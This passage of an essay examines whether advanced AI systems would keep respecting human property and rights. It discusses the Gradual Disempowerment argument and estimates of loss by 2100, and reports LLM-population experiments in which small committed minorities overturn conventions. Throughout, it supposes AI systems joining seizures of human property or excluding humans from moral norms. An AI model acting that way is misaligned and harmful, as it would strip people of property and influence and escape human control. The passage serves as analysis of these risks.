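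Rising market prices alone might ruin such a family. Suppose it has an income of 100 and spends 20 on food and energy. Its income then triples, but competition from data centres makes food and energy twenty times as expensive. The same food and energy now cost 400, but the family has only 300. This could happen without any theft, even if the courts kept enforcing the family's property rights.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud (2025), describe this as one way humans could lose everything without a coup. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, so firms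 have to please the people who earn and spend that money. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even dictators have needed people to staff the secret police.

If AI systems replaced workers, wages would fall and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws that might otherwise restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making each AI system obey its owner would prevent this, because owners and governments would still face competition from rivals who relied less on humans.

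Duvenaud said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property were best for growth. If he is right, many human rights depend on free people being useful, and AI would end that usefulness. This is close to the realist account of norms, though it concerns relations between a state and its citizens. Usefulness cannot be the full explanation, because the abolitionists in Britain did not need the Africans whose transport they opposed, and the campaign continued for decades at considerable expense. But the abolitionists had political influence in Britain, whereas humans in this future would no longer have influence among AI systems.

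Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Assadi had a narrower outcome in mind, so their estimates are not directly comparable. Duvenaud is less certain about property. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever, and says keeping them alive may be very cheap.

### AI systems that believe in the norm

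In the examples so far, AI systems respect human property only when it is in their interest. They might also believe that they ought to respect it. A system that gives the norm itself a weight of 9 would refuse to join the seizure in the last row of the table, which is worth 8, but would still join one worth 20. Such a belief could therefore protect humans even after AI systems had learned to tell human property from their own.

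AI systems would be newcomers to human norms, but unlike Japan or the new members of the European Union, they are built by the people who teach them those norms. Assadi thinks developers can already produce a system that cares about people, and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. Filan doubts that we can infer much from this about other companies' models or far more capable ones. He also suggests that training a system to think a great deal about humans might make it more likely to come to hate them. Assadi finds this plausible but isn't persuaded, because alignment seems to him to be working so far.

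Even if the first AI systems are well disposed toward humans, Assadi expects later ones to drift, because some kinds of system will be copied more than others and their values will change along with the rest of their minds. He therefore wants property rules in place by the time belief has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. Ideas that harmed the people who held them have tended to die out with those people, but ideas that spread among machines would no longer depend on human survival.

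Even sincere belief in a norm would protect humans only if the systems thought it covered beings who are weak and no longer useful. The farmer who takes eggs may believe in property as sincerely as anyone, without applying it to hens. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, which contains many defences of property and human rights, and also many accounts of how people have excluded animals and foreigners from them. AI systems could learn both the norms and the exclusions, as Suzuki says Japan did from Europe.

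### Conventions among language models

Researchers cannot yet observe AI systems that hold power, but they can study how groups of current language models form and abandon conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model into a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

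The researchers tested four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one version of Claude. All four settled on a shared letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round. In further tests, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3 percent of the time, and groups tended to end up with M. A developer could test each system separately, find no bias, and still be surprised by what many of them did together. If the same is true of moral norms, showing that each AI system respects human property would not show that a society of them will.

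Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. Human groups in the earlier experiment had changed when dissenters reached about a quarter of the group.

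Flint and colleagues measured this dependence more systematically in four small open models, with sets of words such as names for emotions. They used a mathematical model of large groups, which they checked against simulations, to estimate the share of committed agents needed to replace each word with each of the others. With a DeepSeek model, 3 percent was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. They conclude that a convention's stability depends on the alternative it faces.

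If this carries over to property, it weakens Assadi's argument from economic collapse. The Bolshevik experience may show that property rules are stable against a proposal to abolish property. But the alternative that matters for humans is a rule that only AI systems can own property, and the inherited rules could be much less stable against that.

Flint and colleagues also found that a group could sometimes reach a new convention through an intermediate one, with fewer committed agents than a direct change required. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible this way. Helpful routes were rare, and fewer than a tenth of those with a single intermediate step reduced the total number needed. Protection for humans might erode in a similar way, first for owners who produce nothing and later for all humans. The experiments don't show that it would, because they involved arbitrary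 words.

The models in both experiments were also much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, whereas a future society of AI systems would probably include different models. Each agent had instructions to advise a player on how to score points, so its choices are weak evidence of what it believed. More importantly, all the names were equally good. An agent could gain by dropping the old convention only if doing so matched its partner's choice, and no outsider depended on the agents to keep it.
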